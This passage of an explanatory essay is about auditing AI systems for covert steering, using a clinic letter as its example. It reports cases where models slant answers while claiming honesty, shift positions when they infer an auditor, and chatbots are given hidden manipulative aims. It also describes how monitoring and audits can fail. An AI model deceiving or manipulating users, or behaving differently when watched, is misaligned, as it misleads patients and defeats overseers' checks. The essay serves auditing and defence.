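These results are also of limited use for the clinic letter, because most of the categories describe recognisable tactics, and counts of tactics have been poor predictors of a message's effect. A judge with a perfect score on this test could still approve the sentence "90 in 100 people survive this operation", because it is clear, true and calm.

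### When most alarms are false

Half of the answers in the test were manipulative, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a clinic sends 100,000 letters, 1 in 1,000 of which contains steering, and a detector catches 90% of the steered letters but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 90 steered letters and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

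| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steered letters | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 other letters | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of letters that contain steering, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Srivastav and colleagues use this formula to show how quickly a good result can deteriorate. When half of the answers were manipulative, 82% of GPT-4.1's alarms about excessive caution were right and it caught 99% of the cases. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so if only 5% of answers were manipulative, about 19% of the alarms would be right.

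The clinic's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate was 10% even when it had information about what to look for.

Doctors deal with a similar problem in screening by giving everyone with a positive result a better test. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 5,085 flagged letters, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 81 steered letters and about 250 others, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. But two detectors that read the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and a nurse who rereads a flagged letter may have no better test to apply.

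Steering may not be rare, though. An operator that tells its model to raise bookings may affect a large share of its letters, and the reviewer can then examine many letters together to judge whether the system steers patients. Out of 100 letters from an honest system, the same detector would flag about 5. If the system steered 20 of them, the detector would flag about 22, far more than chance would explain. To make this comparison, the reviewer would need to know how often the detector flags honest letters of the same kind. The approach is impractical when steering is rare. If a system steers 1 letter in 1,000, the share of flagged letters rises only from 5% to 5.085%, and detecting that reliably would take roughly half a million letters.

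### Comparing many messages

There is a simple argument that large-scale covert persuasion must leave evidence in what a system writes. A system's hidden aim can influence patients only through the text of its letters. If two systems wrote the same letters equally often to the same patients, the effects would be the same. So a system that changes many decisions must write differently, to at least some patients, from one that doesn't.

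Differences in wording can also be much easier to detect than differences in behaviour. Suppose a model gives the survival figure to 80% of frightened patients and 50% of others. A reviewer would need about 40 letters to each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, compared with the 6,000 patients per group needed to detect a 2.5-point rise in bookings.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used comparisons of this kind to find biases that are not visible in single answers. In one test, they asked models for the most accurate estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so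 a model that ignored the bet would send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

About 90% of the estimates by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. A share of 90% suggests that the bet determined about 80% of the answers, since half of the other 20% would have landed there anyway. But nobody can tell which answers those were, because an estimate such as 36 million giraffe spots looks reasonable by itself.

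The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal what they were aiming for. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started with an estimate of 54 million spots and lowered it to 36 million, below the 40 million at which the money would have gone to the bad cause, while its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest. The reasoning of Qwen and Gemini models more often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

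Another of their tests is closer to emphasis framing. A user with an interesting job was considering a better-paid but duller one and asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their developer, than when the user already worked there. Most of the models tested never mentioned a bias. A reviewer who looked up every paper in one answer could confirm each paper's findings and still miss the pattern, which appears only when answers from the two versions are compared.

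These tests vary a detail that should not affect the answer. Auditors can also compare whole systems. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, set up 100 versions of a Mistral model with different instructions. Half of them had an extra one-sentence instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The researchers asked every version the same questions, measured how much the answers differed, and trained a classifier on versions labeled by whether they had the extra instruction. The classifier then sorted the remaining versions into those with and without it, and was more accurate when it used more questions.

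Auditors can reduce the chance of learning nothing about the hidden sentence by asking more questions. If a share ρ of possible questions reveals nothing about it, the chance that m randomly chosen questions all reveal nothing is ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.7, that is about 3% for 10 questions and less than 0.1% for 20. However, the classifier also needs enough examples of systems with and without the bias, and more questions cannot make up for too few examples. An auditor who does not know what an operator is promoting would not have these examples.

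*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a way to find ideological steering by looking for shifts in a model's answers to related questions. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the auditor has to choose the topic.

Models may also answer auditors differently from ordinary users. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models given standard audit questions inferred in 94% of cases that a researcher was asking. Their political positions moved 28 to 62 percentage points towards those of the presumed auditor. An audit of the clinic's model should therefore use messages that look as if patients wrote them.

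An AI auditor can be biased. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and mostly did not say that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Hiding the writer's name from an AI reviewer is an easy precaution.

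### From a slant to its cause

Suppose an audit shows that the clinic's model gives frightened patients the survival figure unusually often. The audit would not identify the source of the slant, as Camargo (2026) explains in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. The system's output depends on the model's training, hidden instructions, any documents the system looks up, and software that can adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. Different combinations of these can produce identical output.

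For example, one model might choose the survival figure 80% of the time because of its training. Another might choose it 50% of the time, but the clinic's software multiplies the probability of the survival figure by 1.6 and that of the death figure by 0.4, so the second system also uses the survival figure 80% of the time. Reviewers could not tell the two systems apart from the letters alone, however many they read. Camargo proves that this kind of adjustment can give a model any pattern of outputs, as long as the model could already produce every output in that pattern. Camargo shows only that this is technically possible and does not claim that major providers secretly do it.

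Other kinds of information answer different parts of the question.

| What the nurse has | What she could learn | What she still would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One letter | It leaves out the death figure | Whether other patients get the same wording |
| Many letters | Frightened patients get the survival figure more often | Whether kindness, habit or bookings explain this |
| The model's instructions | The clinic told it to raise bookings | What it learned in training |
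| The model's forecast | How many bookings it expects from each version | Whether the forecast is honest and accurate |
| Bookings after letters sent at random | The average effect of each version | Why the model chose one version |

An effect is intended only if it explains the choice of words, so a trial alone cannot show that an effect was intended. An auditor could also remove an instruction to raise bookings and see whether the slant disappears. If the slant came from training, the auditor would need either records of how the developer scored earlier letters or a second copy of the model trained with a different reward.

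Camargo proposes that operators keep a signed, tamper-evident record of which model, settings and software produced their output. This would help an auditor check that the clinic used the system it declared, though it would not settle whether that system was fair.

Asking the model for a forecast takes much less work than running a trial, but the denials in the giraffe test are a reason not to rely on its answer. A reviewer could ask a different model, which would at least have no stake in the clinic's bookings. For a trial, the clinic should do the randomising itself. When Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, several too often chose the one they had rated more highly. This bias remained even when the models could use a computer's clock to make a random choice.

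### Reading a model's internal activity

A reviewer with access to the model could also examine the computation that produced a letter. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved towards safety work of this kind. More capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring what they write may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

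Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For the clinic letter, such a tool might show that the patient's fear affected the choice of sentence, even if the model's explanation never mentioned it. That would be stronger evidence of tailoring than the letter alone. But it would not show how the patient responds to the sentence, and a considerate model might also take her fear into account. Outside reviewers would also need the developer's cooperation to use such a tool, unless the model's weights are public.

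### Labels for the reader

Readers rarely detect a hidden aim without help, as Salvi and colleagues found with book shoppers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that points out manipulation while a conversation is under way. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday question. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing risky decisions on someone who asked about managing money.

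After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, the hidden incentive behind it, and an explanation of how it might work on the reader. A summary showed a running count of the tactics used.

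Participants without these labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while those with the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The true reduction may be larger, because the experiment offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and low ratings tend to rise a little anyway.

Participants with labels disputed what the chatbot said in 28.4% of their messages and challenged its motives in 4.6%. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance. People who wrote more messages without resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may already have been easier to persuade.

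The labels were unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plans, not from reading the text. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface displayed that plan. Someone checking a commercial chatbot would not have this information. Two researchers tried labelling 100 replies without it and compared their labels with those of an LLM classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, and the classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

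The experiment therefore shows how much readers can benefit from correct labels, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them from text alone. It also does not separate the effect of naming tactics from the effects of the opening warning and of revealing the incentive. None of the participants talked to an honest chatbot, so it is unknown how much a false label would discourage people from following good advice. If steering is as rare as in the clinic calculation, most labels from an ordinary detector would be false.

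### When the reader is another model

The reader can also be an AI that learns from the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which one model, told to be obsessed with cats, wrote continuations of number sequences. A second model trained on these numbers sometimes showed a fondness for cats too, although the numbers never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of adjusting a model by training a small set of added weights, so the effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. These results show that a reviewer can miss what a text does to a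 model trained on it. They are weak evidence about human readers, because reading a letter does not adjust a patient's brain in the way that training adjusts a model's weights.

### What the EU's ban would require

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers only techniques that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

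Either the objective or the effect of distorting someone's decision satisfies the distortion condition, so a regulator would not have to prove that the clinic intended it. But it is unclear whether choosing between two accurate risk figures would count as a manipulative technique, especially if the model learned to do it from bookings and nobody at the clinic knew.

To prove an objective, a regulator would need evidence such as instructions, internal messages or training records. An instruction to increase bookings would probably not be enough, since a clinic can try to increase them by informing patients well. An instruction to withhold the death figure from frightened patients would be much stronger evidence.

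Proving an effect would take an experiment, such as comparing patients who get the letter with patients who get independent advice. This could suggest that the letter distorted some decisions, but it would not show which patients were affected.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that current methods cannot detect manipulation as well as the ban assumes. This is a serious problem for a regulator who can only read a system's output. A regulator who can obtain training records or arrange a trial is in a better position, but someone would first have to suspect the system. They might begin to suspect it after comparing a few dozen letters, some written to frightened patients and some to unfrightened ones.

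Harm may be the hardest condition to establish. Camargo points out that a slight change in wording may cause no measurable injury to any one person even if its effects add up across a large population. If the clinic's letters led to 25 extra operations per 1,000 patients, and the operation kills 10 in 100 people, two or three of those 25 patients would be expected to die from it. The clinic could reply that others among the 25 would have died without surgery, so the regulator would need evidence about what happens to patients who decline it.
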